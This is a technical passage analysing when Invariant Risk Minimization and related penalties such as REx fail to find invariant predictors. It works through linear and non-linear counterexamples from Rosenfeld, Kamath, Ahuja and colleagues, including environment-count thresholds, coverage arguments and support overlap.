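The threshold theorem leaves open how much the bad predictor relies on the environmental features. It might owe only a small part of its advantage to them, in which case it would do little harm. A further theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues shows that the reliance can be complete. With E ≤ d_e and linearly independent means, there is a predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint, uses only p·z_e and makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every training environment where

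σ_e·μ̃ > |μ_c|/σ_c

and the classes are not too unequal in size for their separation. The left side measures how well p·z_e separates the classes, and the right side measures how well all the invariant features together separate them.

In the example with means (3, 1) and (1, 3), these numbers are 2.83 and 1. A predictor that uses p·z_e and ignores z_c is right 99.8% of the time in training and 0.2% of the time when the means reverse sign. IRM would not select this predictor, because adding z_c lowers the training risk. But the theorem shows that a predictor can satisfy IRM's constraint and have a low training risk without being close to the invariant one.

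With equal variances, σ_e·μ̃ is the distance from the origin to the affine hull of the means, divided by σ_e. Each new environment enlarges the hull and usually brings it closer to the origin, so the environmental features' advantage shrinks gradually. Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated this by drawing a base vector from a standard Gaussian and then drawing each environment's mean around it with variance 4 in every direction. For σ_e² = 1, the separation closely followed √(d_e − E). If μ_c also comes from a standard Gaussian and σ_c = 1, the separation for the invariant features is typically √d_c, so the environmental features lose their advantage at about E = d_e − d_c. With 100 environmental and 10 invariant features, that is about 90 environments.

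These figures depend on a single environmental feature being about as informative as a single invariant one. If the environmental features are noisier, the crossover comes earlier, at about d_e − σ_e²·d_c. After the crossover, a predictor that combines both kinds of feature still has a lower training risk than the invariant one until the number of environments reaches the threshold.

The failure also occurs when the environmental features have different variances in different directions. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) allowed almost any covariance matrix in each environment. They proved that when E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent, there is still a purely environmental feature for which one classifier is optimal in every training environment.

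In their proof, as in the three-variable regression, each environment restricts the weights on the environmental features to an ellipsoid that passes through the origin. For almost all covariance matrices, d_e of these ellipsoids meet in an even number of points. The origin is one of these points, so there must be at least one more, and it corresponds to a feature that carries information about the label. IRM may prefer that feature if it separates the classes well enough.

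### Tests on synthetic data

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold on data from their own model, with three invariant and six environmental features. They chose the parameters so that the invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, while the environmental features allowed 99.8% on new data without a shift. IRM therefore had to give up a lot of training accuracy to find the invariant solution. They ran IRM five times, with new environmental parameters each time, and tested each predictor on unseen environments from the same distribution, then again with the environmental means reversed.

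With up to six environments, IRM performed essentially like ERM, doing well without a shift and failing badly when the means reversed. Above six, the threshold given by the theorem, it did far better under reversal and came close to the optimal invariant predictor.

Optimization was unstable, though, and IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless λ and the learning rate were just right. Rosenfeld and colleagues searched for one setting that gave reasonable results in all five runs. IRM also occasionally found the invariant solution with exactly six environments, even though a bad predictor scores better in that case. They conjectured that the optimizer did not reach the bad solution because, with E = d_e, it is a single point instead of a subspace.

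If unequal variances leave one isolated bad predictor at seven environments, an optimizer might miss that one too, so success with seven environments doesn't show whether the threshold is d_e + 1 or d_e + 2. It does support the broader claim that IRM's behaviour changes when the number of environments reaches roughly the number of environmental features.

Wang and colleagues later tested the equal-variance case, where the required number of environments is exactly d_e + 1. They trained linear predictors with five invariant and five environmental features, using 2 to 10 environments, 10,000 examples from each and 50 random seeds. Their own method, which locates the invariant features from the class means, matched the optimal invariant predictor once there were more than five environments. IRMv1 needed more environments than their method did. So d_e + 1 is a minimum for the exact IRM problem,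 and training with the gradient penalty on finite data can take more.

### Penalties on the variance of the risks

Several later methods replace IRM's constraint with a different measure of invariance. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) introduced a method that minimizes the average training risk plus λ times the variance of the risks across environments. A larger λ puts more weight on making the risks equal. REx was meant to be robust to larger shifts than those in the training data.

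It fails in the worked example for the same reason as IRM. The score 2z_c + 4z_e1 + 4z_e2 has the same distribution given the label in both training environments, so its risk is the same in both and the penalty is zero for any λ. The score also has a lower average risk than the optimal invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved this in general for E ≤ d_e environments with linearly independent means and equal variances.

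If the variances are equal across environments, the same condition for success also applies when λ is unlimited. A linear score has the same spread in every environment, so two environments have equal risk only if the score has the same mean in both. The weights on the environmental features must again be perpendicular to every difference between the means. If these differences span the space, the weights must be zero.

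Unequal variances require a different construction because REx compares risks, not the best coefficients. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose a direction p for which p·μ_e is proportional to σ_e instead of σ_e². A predictor based on p·z_e alone then has the same error rate in every training environment. If the risk is the error rate and p·z_e separates the classes well enough, this predictor has a lower REx objective than the optimal invariant one for every λ. In their simulations, the environmental features again had an advantage until the number of environments was near d_e − d_c.

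REx also fails in the case with variances of 1 and 4, even though E = d_e + 1. The predictor that IRM selects there has different error rates in the two environments, so REx would penalize it for that difference. But the sign of z_c + 0.707z_e is right 92% of the time in both environments. With the error rate as the risk, this predictor therefore scores better under REx than the invariant one does, yet its accuracy drops to 59% and 41% when the environmental means reverse.

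## The non-linear argument that environments must cover the space

When the inputs are a non-linear function of the hidden features, as photographs are, adding environments no longer removes bad solutions one dimension at a time. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed this by constructing a predictor that ignores environmental features on almost all the training data but uses them, as ERM does, almost everywhere else. The predictor ignores these features only in regions that the training environments occupy, so Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that those environments must approximately cover the space of possible ones.

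The hidden features still follow the Gaussian model of the linear case, but f can now be any function that loses no information, and the featurizer can be any function at all. This freedom makes the exact constraint hard to analyse, so Rosenfeld and colleagues studied a penalized objective instead:

minimize the average over training environments of Rᵉ + λ·|∇Rᵉ|²

Here ∇Rᵉ is the gradient of the risk with respect to all the classifier's coefficients. IRMv1 uses only the derivative with respect to a single scale factor. For a given classifier, a tiny gradient makes that derivative tiny too, so the argument also applies to IRMv1.

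### A featurizer that depends on location

The construction relies on a property of high-dimensional Gaussians. Suppose there are 1,000 environmental features, each with variance 1. The squared distance between an example's environmental features and their mean is then a sum of 1,000 squared standard Gaussians, which averages 1,000 and has a standard deviation of about 45. Nearly every example therefore lies close to a sphere of squared radius 1,000, and a ball of squared radius 1,500 contains practically all of them.

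In the general case, each training environment gets two balls of squared radius ε·σ_e²·d_e, where ε is greater than 1 and σ_e² is the environmental variance. One ball is centred on μ_e, where the positive examples lie, and the other on −μ_e, where the negative ones lie.

The featurizer works as follows:

- If z_e lies in any of the balls, it outputs z_c, with zeros in place of the environmental features.
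- If z_e lies outside all of them, it outputs both z_c and z_e.

One fixed classifier acts on this output. It has the same constant and the same weights on z_c as the optimal invariant predictor. Its weights on z_e, called b, minimize the average training loss when the other coefficients stay fixed. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this classifier ERM-optimal. Inside the balls, b is multiplied by zeros, which leaves the optimal invariant predictor. Outside the balls, the predictor is the ERM predictor.

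A sufficiently flexible featurizer can do this because f loses no information. It can recover z_c and z_e from the input and check whether z_e lies in a ball. It doesn't need the example's environment label.

The balls come in pairs so that positive and negative examples are equally likely to lie inside them. Knowing that an example is inside gives no information about its label, so the invariant coefficients remain optimal there.

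### The effect on the training objective

The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d_e·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

For d_e = 1,000 and ε = 1.5, this bound is exp(−31.25), or about 3 in 10¹⁴. A sharper standard inequality gives about 3 in 10²¹. During training, the constructed predictor can differ from the optimal invariant one only on these rare examples.

They affect the two parts of the objective differently. Inside the balls, the environmental outputs are zero, so they add nothing to the gradient. Outside, each example adds at most the size of its features, because the error multiplying them is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1. The gradient is therefore proportional to p at most, and the penalty, which squares it, to p². Rosenfeld and colleagues give the bound

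penalty ≤ a constant × p²·(c_ε·d_e + the average of |μ_e|²),

where c_ε depends only on ε when the variances are 1.

The proof treats the gradient for the invariant coefficients as zero. This is true inside the balls but not generally outside them, where b may be too strong or too weak for a given environment. The omission is harmless, and the missing term is at most proportional to p² and small when there are few invariant features.

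The ERM weights help only on examples outside the balls, so they reduce the training loss in proportion to p. When p is tiny, p² is far smaller, so this reduction outweighs the penalty unless λ is enormous.

Suppose, for example, that there are ten training environments, the classes are equally common, and all variances are 1. There is one invariant feature, with mean 1, so the optimal invariant predictor has an accuracy of 84%. There are also 1,000 environmental features, and each entry of each environment's mean is 0.5 plus a separate draw from a standard Gaussian.

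The optimal invariant predictor has an average logistic loss of 0.36. In these environments, the environmental features separate the classes almost perfectly, even for examples slightly outside the balls, so using them outside the balls lowers the loss by nearly 0.36 per example there. The penalty is at most about 2,760·p², or 2 × 10⁻²⁴. The constructed predictor therefore has a lower objective than the optimal invariant one for every λ up to at least 5 billion. With the sharper bound on the share of examples outside the balls, this limit rises to about 4 × 10¹⁶. For comparison, the tuned λ in Colored MNIST was about 91,000.

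An infinite λ, which corresponds to IRM's exact constraint, would exclude this predictor because its gradient is tiny but not zero. But this distinction depends on unlimited data. With a billion training examples, the probability that any lie outside the balls is less than 3 in 100,000. If none do, the two predictors agree on the entire training set and have the same loss and penalty, so no value of λ can separate them. In the talk on their paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues called them "totally indistinguishable" when the number of samples grows only polynomially with the dimension.

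The advantage under unlimited data also depends on ERM having the lower loss on the examples outside the balls. This isn't guaranteed, because the ERM weights minimize the loss over all training examples, not over this unusual subset. Rosenfeld and colleagues say only that the constructed predictor will "often" be preferred. In the example, the environmental features are so informative that the condition holds easily.

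### Examples from a new environment

An example from a new environment lies in a ball only if it is close enough to the ball's centre. Its squared distance from a training mean μ_e is typically about

|μ_new − μ_e|² + d_e.

The first term comes from the gap between the two means, and the second from the example's noise. The example therefore tends to lie outside the ball once the squared gap between the means exceeds (ε − 1)·d_e. For ε = 1.5, that threshold is an average squared difference of 0.5 per environmental feature.

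Suppose the new environment's mean comes from the same distribution as the ten training means. The difference between any two such means has variance 2 in each coordinate, so the squared distance between them is about 2,000. The new examples are then at a squared distance of about 3,000, or 3d_e, from each training mean, while the balls extend only to a squared distance of 1,500. The probability that a new example lies in any of the 20 balls is below 1 in 10⁴⁰.

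So the constructed predictor uses environmental features in a new environment that is no more unusual than the training ones. It avoids using them in the training environments only because each has its own pair of balls. If one training environment's pair were removed, almost all of that environment's examples would lie outside the remaining balls too.

The size of ε balances two requirements. Larger balls contain more of the training data, but they also contain more of the new environments. In high dimensions, a small margin is enough to contain nearly all the training data, as these values show:

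| Environmental features, d_e | ε | Bound on the share of training examples outside | Average squared change per feature that takes typical new examples outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.7% | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 in 10⁶ | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3 in 10¹⁴ | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.05 | 3 in 10¹⁴ | 0.05 |

With 10 environmental features, the means must move by about two standard deviations per feature before typical examples leave the balls, but with 100,000 features, about 0.22 standard deviations is enough. The failure therefore occurs mainly in high dimensions.

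It also requires a large total change, either spread over many features or very large in a few. If the means in the example differed in only 10 of the 1,000 environmental features, by the same amount per feature, the squared gap would be about 20. New examples would be at a squared distance of about 1,020, well inside the balls, and the predictor would not use the environmental features.

### The theorem's condition and its bound

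The theorem itself uses a stricter condition. For some δ > 0, the new mean must satisfy

|μ_new − μ_e| ≥ (√ε + δ)·√d_e and |μ_new + μ_e| ≥ (√ε + δ)·√d_e

for every training environment, again with variances of 1. The constructed predictor then agrees with the ERM predictor on all but a fraction q of the new environment's examples, where

q = 2E/(√π·δ) · exp(−δ²).

The proof replaces each ball with a half-space that contains it. The half-space's boundary is tangent to the ball at the point nearest to the new mean. The new mean is at least (√ε + δ)√d_e from the ball's centre, and the ball's radius is √ε·√d_e, so the boundary is at least δ√d_e from the new mean. Adding up the probabilities of the 2E half-spaces gives an upper bound on the share of examples inside the balls.

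The calculation of those probabilities contains two errors. A Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction also has variance 1 along the line to a ball's centre, so the share of examples beyond the boundary is at most 1 − F(δ√d_e). The proof instead uses a variance of d_e along that line, which gives the much larger value 1 − F(δ).

The other error makes the bound too small. The proof bounds 1 − F(δ) by exp(−δ²)/(√π·δ), but Kschischang (2017), in *The Complementary Error Function*, derives this formula for the area under both tails of a Gaussian with variance 1/2. At δ = 2 the formula gives 0.005, but 1 − F(2) is 0.023.

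The overestimate of the variance outweighs this second error whenever there are at least two environmental features. The published q is therefore still a valid upper bound, but it is very loose in high dimensions. In the example, the means are about 44.7 apart and the balls have radius 38.7, so the boundary is about 6 standard deviations from the new mean, and δ is about 0.19. The published formula gives q ≈ 57, which is uninformative because a fraction can't exceed 1. With the correct variance, the bound is about 2 in 10⁸.

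This correction strengthens the theorem. The loose bound led Rosenfeld and colleagues to claim failure for environments slightly outside the region where the training means are likely to lie, with a separation of order √(d_e·log E). The corrected calculation shows that the constructed predictor already behaves like ERM on typical environments inside that region.

The full theorem also allows the variances to differ between environments. If the new environment is noisier than the training ones, its examples spread more widely and the bound on q weakens. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the proof doesn't require opposite class means or equal variances in every direction, and that it could work for any distribution whose samples concentrate around their mean.

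### Reversed correlations

Using the environmental features does no harm if they keep their usual relation to the label. In the example, the ERM weights b are close to twice the average of the ten training means. In a new environment from the same distribution, the environmental part of the score for a positive example averages about +500, with a standard deviation of about 37. The predictor is right almost every time, while the optimal invariant predictor is right 84% of the time.

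If the signs of the new environment's mean are reversed, the average becomes about −500 and the predictor is wrong almost every time. The one invariant feature adds only about 2 to the score, far too little to offset this. The optimal invariant predictor is still right 84% of the time.

To prove such a failure in general, the theorem needs an assumption about the training environments. The best weights for one environment alone are 2μ_e, which give a positive example an average environmental score of 2|μ_e|². The ERM weights must achieve at least a fixed fraction of this score in every training environment:

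b·μ_e ≥ (1 − γ)·2|μ_e|², for some γ between 0 and 1, with 1 excluded.

Under this assumption, the environments are similar enough for one set of weights to be useful in all of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider it natural, since people use IRM when they expect ERM to do well in training and fail in other environments. If the assumption holds for only some of the environmental features, the argument applies to those.

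Suppose also that μ_new = −Σ α_e·μ_e, a reversed combination of the training means, and that

Σ α_e·|μ_e|² ≥ (|μ_c|²/σ_c² + |β₀|/2 + σ_ERM)/(1 − γ).

Here β₀ is the constant log(η/(1 − η)), and σ_ERM is the standard deviation of the ERM score. The proof also requires the weights α_e to be non-negative, an assumption missing from the theorem's statement. The condition requires the reversed environmental correlations to outweigh the invariant features and any imbalance between the classes by at least two standard deviations. If the new environment also satisfies the separation condition, the constructed predictor's error rate is above 0.975 − q.

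In the example, the ERM weights give an average score of about 700 in each training environment, while that environment's own best weights give 2,500. The ERM weights are therefore far from optimal, with γ at about 0.72. Failure is still almost complete, because weak correlations in 1,000 features add up to a strong signal. Rosenfeld and colleagues roughly estimate that γ is near zero, which is accurate when the part of the means common to all environments is much larger than the variation around it.

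Exactly reversing one training environment doesn't cause this failure. Its new mean is −μ_e, the centre of a ball, so the predictor doesn't use the environmental features and remains 84% accurate. In the linear examples, by contrast, reversing the training means made IRM's predictor almost always wrong. In the non-linear construction, the error rate is near 100% only when the environment is both unfamiliar and reversed.

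### Other invariance penalties

Changing the measure of invariance does not remove the problem. The constructed predictor would still match the optimal invariant predictor on almost all the training data and ERM on most unfamiliar data, because neither fact depends on the training objective. Only the size of the penalty would have to be recalculated.

REx penalizes the variance of the risks across environments. Suppose the risk is the error rate. The optimal invariant predictor has the same error rate in every environment, and the constructed predictor differs from it on at most a fraction p of the examples. The constructed predictor's error rates therefore lie within an interval of width p, and their variance is at most p²/4, which is about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ in the example. This predictor also makes fewer errors outside the balls, so its REx objective is lower than that of the optimal invariant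 predictor for any λ up to about 2 × 10¹³.

Rosenfeld and colleagues say that the same reasoning gives similar results for the other objectives they consider. The common weakness is that these methods measure invariance on the training distributions, where the two predictors hardly ever differ.

### The cost of covering the space

In the linear model with equal variances, 101 suitable environments are enough for 100 environmental features, however far away future environments are. A linear predictor must apply the same weights everywhere, so evidence from one region restricts its behaviour in all the others. The non-linear featurizer can behave differently in different regions, so a new training environment adds two balls but does not restrict the predictor elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore say that the intuition of counting degrees of freedom is "simply wrong" here.

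In the non-linear case, coverage instead requires training examples near almost every place where future examples may lie. In the Gaussian model, the means of future environments could lie anywhere, so no finite number of training environments can cover them all. Even covering a bounded region can require an enormous number.

Doubling the radius of a ball in 100 dimensions multiplies its volume by 2¹⁰⁰, so covering the larger ball takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ balls of the original size, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. This is a special case of a standard result that Rinaldo and Choe (2016) prove in their lecture notes, *Advanced Statistical Theory I*. The true number is higher because balls can't fill the space without overlapping, but the same result shows that it is at most 5¹⁰⁰. Each training environment supplies two balls, so at least 2⁹⁹ environments are needed.

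In the example with 1,000 environmental features, even if a researcher randomly sampled 10⁴⁰ training environments instead of ten, less than 3% of the examples from a new environment of the same kind would lie in any of the balls. By contrast, 1,001 environments from this distribution would almost certainly be enough for exact IRM in the linear model.

The number of balls needed depends on how many directions future environments can vary in. If their means all lie on a line segment, the number grows in proportion to the segment's length, not exponentially with d_e. Restricting the possible environments therefore helps in the non-linear case too, but a few training environments can determine what happens at any distance from them only in the linear case.

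These numbers apply to featurizers that can behave differently in every region. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested that limiting the featurizer's complexity might allow some improvement over ERM, but left the question open.

### Whether coverage makes IRM unnecessary

Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that IRM can generalize if the training environments cover the possible ones. But they argue that IRM would then be unnecessary, because ERM or distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the largest risk over a set of distributions, should perform just as well. This is the more damaging half of their argument, since it means IRM works only where simpler methods also work.

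The claim about DRO is easy to justify when the training environments include every possible one, because DRO then directly minimizes the worst-case risk that IRM targets.

It also holds when every future environment is a mixture of training environments, such as a set of photographs with 30% from one country and 70% from another. The risk on that set is 30% of the first country's risk plus 70% of the second's, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) state in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* that, in general, the largest risk over all mixtures of the training environments equals the largest risk over the training environments.

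They also considered the form of extrapolation that motivated REx. Here the weights in the combination still add up to 1 but can be slightly negative, down to −α. The worst case is then

(1 + Eα)·(the largest training risk) − α·(the sum of the training risks).

This too depends only on the risks in the training environments. A method can minimize it without looking for invariant features.

The case for ERM is weaker, because a low average risk can hide a high risk in one environment. But ERM can still do well on Colored MNIST if the test environment is added to the two training environments in equal proportion. Colour then disagrees with the label 20%, 10% and 90% of the time, or 40% on average, while the digit class disagrees only 25% of the time. An ideal classifier that receives only the digit class and the colour, trained with ERM, therefore always follows the digit class. It is 75% accurate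 in all three environments, the same as the optimal invariant predictor.

Now suppose nine environments have 10% disagreement and one has 90%. Colour disagrees only 18% of the time in the pooled data, so ERM follows colour. ERM is then right 90% of the time in the nine environments but only 10% of the time in the last, even though the training data cover every environment in question. DRO would choose the digit class, because relying on colour would raise the risk in one kind of environment or the other. Coverage therefore makes IRM unnecessary with DRO, but ERM also needs a reasonable balance between the environments.

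Rosenfeld and colleagues offered a different argument for ERM, using a repeated game. In each round, a learner chooses a predictor, an adversary chooses a mixture of a fixed set of environments, and the learner incurs the predictor's risk on that mixture. The measure of success is regret, the learner's total risk minus that of the best single predictor chosen with hindsight. They proved that, for strongly convex losses, no method can guarantee a better rate of regret than ERM or a noisy variant of it. This holds both for mixtures and for the limited form of extrapolation. The result concerns performance over many rounds, during which the learner keeps receiving new environments, and does not guarantee that ERM does well in the single worst environment.

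Being a mixture of training environments also differs from being covered in the ball construction. An environment whose mean lies halfway between two training means is not a mixture of those two environments, because its examples cluster around the midpoint instead of the two original means. In environments merely near the training ones, ERM or DRO would be expected to match IRM, but this is not a theorem. It is plausible when the risk changes little over short distances, but a flexible predictor's risk may change more abruptly.

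## What the non-linear argument does and does not prove

The statement that IRM fails without coverage combines three claims. The first is that a bad predictor exists that almost satisfies IRM's constraint and matches the optimal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data. The second is that IRM's objective ranks a bad predictor above the invariant one. The third is that training finds a bad predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved the first, argued for the second under certain conditions, and did not address the third.

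### Existence, preference and training

In their closing remark on the theorem, they write that "it's possible for the IRM solution to perform poorly" on environments that differ moderately from the training ones, which is a more careful claim than their informal summary.

The second claim is harder to establish than the first because a predictor can beat the optimal invariant predictor without minimizing the objective. In the earlier example with ten environments and 1,000 environmental features, neither the constructed predictor nor the invariant one minimizes the objective. The plain ERM predictor is almost never wrong in any of the ten training environments, so its loss and gradient are practically zero. IRM fails in this example, but it would fail even without the ball construction.

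Whether training finds a bad predictor depends on the network and the optimizer. If no training example lies outside the balls, the data don't determine what the featurizer does there, so its behaviour depends on the architecture and the initial weights. It may or may not keep ignoring the environmental features. Optimizers can also miss the minimum in a way that helps IRM, as they sometimes did in the synthetic tests of the linear model.

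Defenders of the theorem can reply that IRM was meant to guarantee robustness, and that if its objective can't separate a robust predictor from a fragile one, a good result is due to the network, the optimizer or luck. This reply is correct, but it shows only that IRM doesn't guarantee robustness, not that a trained network will fail.

### Environments that barely overlap

Kamath and colleagues object that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the featurizer memorize the training environments. But the proof only requires a gap between the new environment and the training ones. It would still work with one pair of balls if all the training environments were identical.

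The gaps between training environments explain why a new environment from the same source also falls outside the balls. If the training environments overlapped heavily and future ones came from the same source, the balls would cover most future examples too. The objection is therefore a reason to expect the failure less often, but it doesn't refute the theorem. That reason is weak in high dimensions, where small shifts add up.

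Whether IRM's constraint restricts the predictor also depends on overlap between training environments, because the constraint applies only to feature values they share. Suppose every photograph carries a watermark of the country it came from. A featurizer that passes on the whole image never outputs the same value for two countries, so the constraint doesn't restrict the classifier that uses its output. A single predictor that is optimal for every country's photographs also has zero penalty in IRMv1. With a flexible network and unlimited data, IRM then reduces to ERM, however many countries there are.

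### A smoother or simpler featurizer

The constructed featurizer changes abruptly at the edge of each ball, but a smoothness requirement would not rule out a similar one. In the example with 1,000 environmental features, training examples lie about 32 units from the centre of their ball, the ball's edge is at about 39, and examples from a typical new environment lie at about 55. A smoother version can introduce the environmental features gradually over the roughly 16 units between the edge and the new examples. Its output changes only a few times as fast as it would if the featurizer simply copied the features.

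The rule isn't complicated either. Once the featurizer has recovered the hidden features, checking whether a point lies in one of 20 balls takes 20 quadratic expressions. A restriction helps only if it makes a rule's behaviour on the training data determine its behaviour elsewhere, as linearity does.

### An exact constraint

Although the exact constraint excludes the constructed predictor, a flexible featurizer can satisfy that constraint in a different way.

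Suppose the classes are equally common and there is one invariant feature, with mean y and variance 1. The one environmental feature also has variance 1, and its mean is y in the first training environment and 2y in the second. With a linear featurizer, these two environments are enough for IRM to succeed.

A featurizer could output the sign of z_e when z_e lies between −3 and 3, and the opposite sign otherwise. For positive examples in the first environment, it is wrong for the 15.9% that fall below 0 and the 2.3% that exceed 3. In the second environment, 2.3% fall below 0 and 15.9% exceed 3. The output therefore agrees with the label 81.9% of the time in both environments. A threshold of about 3.0002 instead of 3 makes the two rates exactly equal, so the featurizer satisfies the exact constraint.

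A predictor that combines this output with the invariant feature is right 89% of the time in both environments, compared with 84% for the optimal invariant predictor. It also has a lower loss, so exact IRM doesn't choose the invariant predictor. When the environmental means reverse, the combined predictor's accuracy falls to 66%.

A third environment with mean 3y rules out this featurizer, whose accuracy there is 50%. But a featurizer with more switching points can equalize its accuracy across more environments. For any finite list of different positive means, some featurizer has the same accuracy, above 50%, in all the corresponding environments. This follows from Lyapunov's convexity theorem, a standard result about dividing a space into parts that have prescribed probabilities under several distributions. If the means stay within a fixed range, the achievable accuracy falls towards 50%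 as environments are added. A featurizer with a limited number of switching points can equalize its accuracy across only a limited number of environments, so requiring a simple featurizer does help here.

Requiring the constraint to hold exactly also causes trouble with finite data, because sampling noise makes it unlikely that any useful predictor satisfies it. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with their two-bit version of Colored MNIST. They write an environment as (α, β), where α is how often the digit class disagrees with the label and β is how often the colour does.

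With training environments (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3), both exact IRM and its scalar-classifier version found the predictor that uses only the digit. Changing each probability by at most 0.005, to imitate sampling error, made the scalar version select a predictor that always outputs zero. IRMv1 behaved much as before at small λ but switched to the same useless predictor as λ increased. In practice λ has to stay finite, the case Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed.

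### When a small range of environments is enough

Kamath and colleagues also asked when invariance in a limited range of environments extends to all the others. They described each environment by a setting θ, such as the rate at which colour disagrees with the label, and looked for conditions on how the data distribution depends on θ.

The counterexample shows that continuity isn't enough. In it, θ runs from 0 to 1. As θ rises to 1/4, the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time, while the colour's rate of disagreement rises from 0% to 30%. Above 1/4, the colour's rate stays at 30% and the digit's rises from 10% to 100%. Even infinitely many training environments with θ below 1/4 would not reveal that the digit later becomes unreliable.

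The result changes if the dependence on θ is *analytic*, which means that a power series describes it around each point. The values of an analytic function on any small interval determine it everywhere, so the data distributions within the training range determine those outside it. Under this assumption, when the inputs and labels take finitely many values, almost any two environments are enough to determine which predictors satisfy the exact constraint in every environment. This is because a finite set of inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and two environments chosen at random will almost surely show which groupings are unstable.

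There are finitely many possible digital photographs, so two environments would be enough in principle. But a featurizer could group images so that each group's average label was almost the same in both environments, and the difference would be too small to detect with any realistic dataset.

For continuous inputs, Kamath and colleagues required training settings that fill a region of positive volume, and left open whether a finite number could be enough. The featurizer with switching points shows that a finite number is not enough in general, since the distributions in that example are analytic in the mean.

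Their theorem nevertheless contradicts a literal reading of the coverage claim. With fixed variances, the Gaussian environments of Rosenfeld and colleagues are analytic in their means. If the training means filled even a tiny ball, any predictor that satisfied the exact constraint would be invariant at every distance. This guarantee would require infinitely many environments, unlimited data and an exact solution. In the 1,000-feature example, hardly any training data points would provide evidence against the constructed predictor.

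### Complete coverage with the wrong result

Coverage can also be complete and IRMv1 still fail. This is what happens in the two-bit case where IRMv1's scalar version does worse than ERM, with training environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25) and test environment (0.1, 0.9). The losses in all three environments are:

| Predictor | Loss in (0.1, 0.2) | Loss in (0.1, 0.25) | Loss in the test environment |
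|---|---|---|---|
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Scalar version behind IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

They proved that if a predictor satisfies the constraint in two different environments with the same α, it satisfies the constraint for every β at that α. This holds for both exact IRM and the scalar version, so adding a third environment with the same α can't rule out any more predictors.

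A derivation that Léon Bottou sent them explains the difference. Code the label, the digit class x₁ and the colour x₂ as +1 or −1, and write a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. For a predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the penalty is zero when

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b.

If this holds for two values of b, it holds for all of them, and 2aw₁w₂ = w₂. One possibility is w₂ = 0, which gives the zero predictor and the invariant one. The other is w₁ = 1/(2a), which gives

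w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)).

For α = 10%, the weights are 0.625 on the digit and ±0.331 on colour. These extra solutions exist only when α is below 14.6% or above 85.4%, so the original Colored MNIST, with α = 25%, has none.

The predictor with a positive weight on colour does not satisfy IRM's exact constraint. When digit and colour both point to +1, the average label is 0.946 in the first training environment and 0.929 in the second. The scalar version misses this difference because it checks only one average over all inputs.

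This predictor's loss is 0.25 − 0.165b, while the invariant predictor's loss is always 0.18. The scalar version therefore picks this predictor whenever colour's average disagreement in training is below about 29%, so even infinitely many environments need not help if the average stays below that level. Adding one environment with 90% disagreement to the original two raises the average to 45%. Both predictors are still candidates, but the invariant one now has the lower loss, so the scalar version picks it.

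All three predictors in the table follow the digit and are right 90% of the time in every environment. The failure is that the scalar version's predictor is too confident when colour agrees with the digit.

Trained networks also behaved differently from the exact solutions. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on the corresponding images 100 times with random settings. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, and the models that did best on each training objective were no better than always predicting zero. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer when the network processed digit and colour separately, a setup closer to the two-bit model.

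Exact IRM can also select the wrong invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues constructed two features, each of which takes the values −1, 0 and 1 and predicts an average label of 0.3 times its value in every environment. Each feature is invariant alone, but the two together are not, so IRM can use only one. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies by environment from −1/6 to 1/3 and controls how often the feature is zero. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second feature, whose loss rises to 0.5 at θ = 1/3, no better than predicting zero. The training environments are enough to identify every invariance in this example, but not to determine which invariant predictor has the lower worst-case risk.

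### Overlap in feature values

Some failures affect every method. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) studied linear classification in which the label records which side of a boundary the invariant features fall on, with a fixed fraction q of the labels flipped. They proved that if the invariant features in the training data are bounded and stay some distance from the boundary, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the best achievable worst-case error, q, across all possible environments.

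Suppose there are two invariant features, u and v, and the label is positive when u > 0. In all the training environments, u lies between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, and v lies between −1 and 1. The rule u + 0.5v > 0 then gives the same label as u > 0 on every training example, so either rule could have produced the training data. But at u = 1 and v = −4, u > 0 predicts a positive label and u + 0.5v > 0 predicts a negative one. All of an environment's examples may lie at that point. Whichever label an algorithm predicts there, its error is 1 − q under one of the two rules.

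The general proof tilts the true boundary in the same way. Suppose every training point is at least c from the boundary and at most R from the origin. Then adding any vector of length up to c/(2R) to the unit vector that defines the boundary changes no training labels.

This argument does not depend on the number of environments or on the environmental features. Even a learner that knew exactly which features were invariant would face the same problem. A guarantee requires *support overlap* for the invariant features, which means that every value they take in a future environment must already occur somewhere in training.

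Linear regression avoids the problem because its labels carry more information. At u = 1, v = 1, the average label is 1 if Y = u plus noise, but 1.5 if Y = u + 0.5v plus noise. Data from a small region can therefore determine the weights, which apply everywhere because the relationship is linear. Ahuja and colleagues showed that environments with bounded features can meet the condition of linear general position, so the guarantee for regression does not require overlap between training and future values.

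The classification model of Rosenfeld and colleagues is closer to regression in this respect. The log-odds of its labels change steadily with the features, so label frequencies also reveal the weights. The impossibility result applies when labels depend only on which side of the boundary the features fall on.

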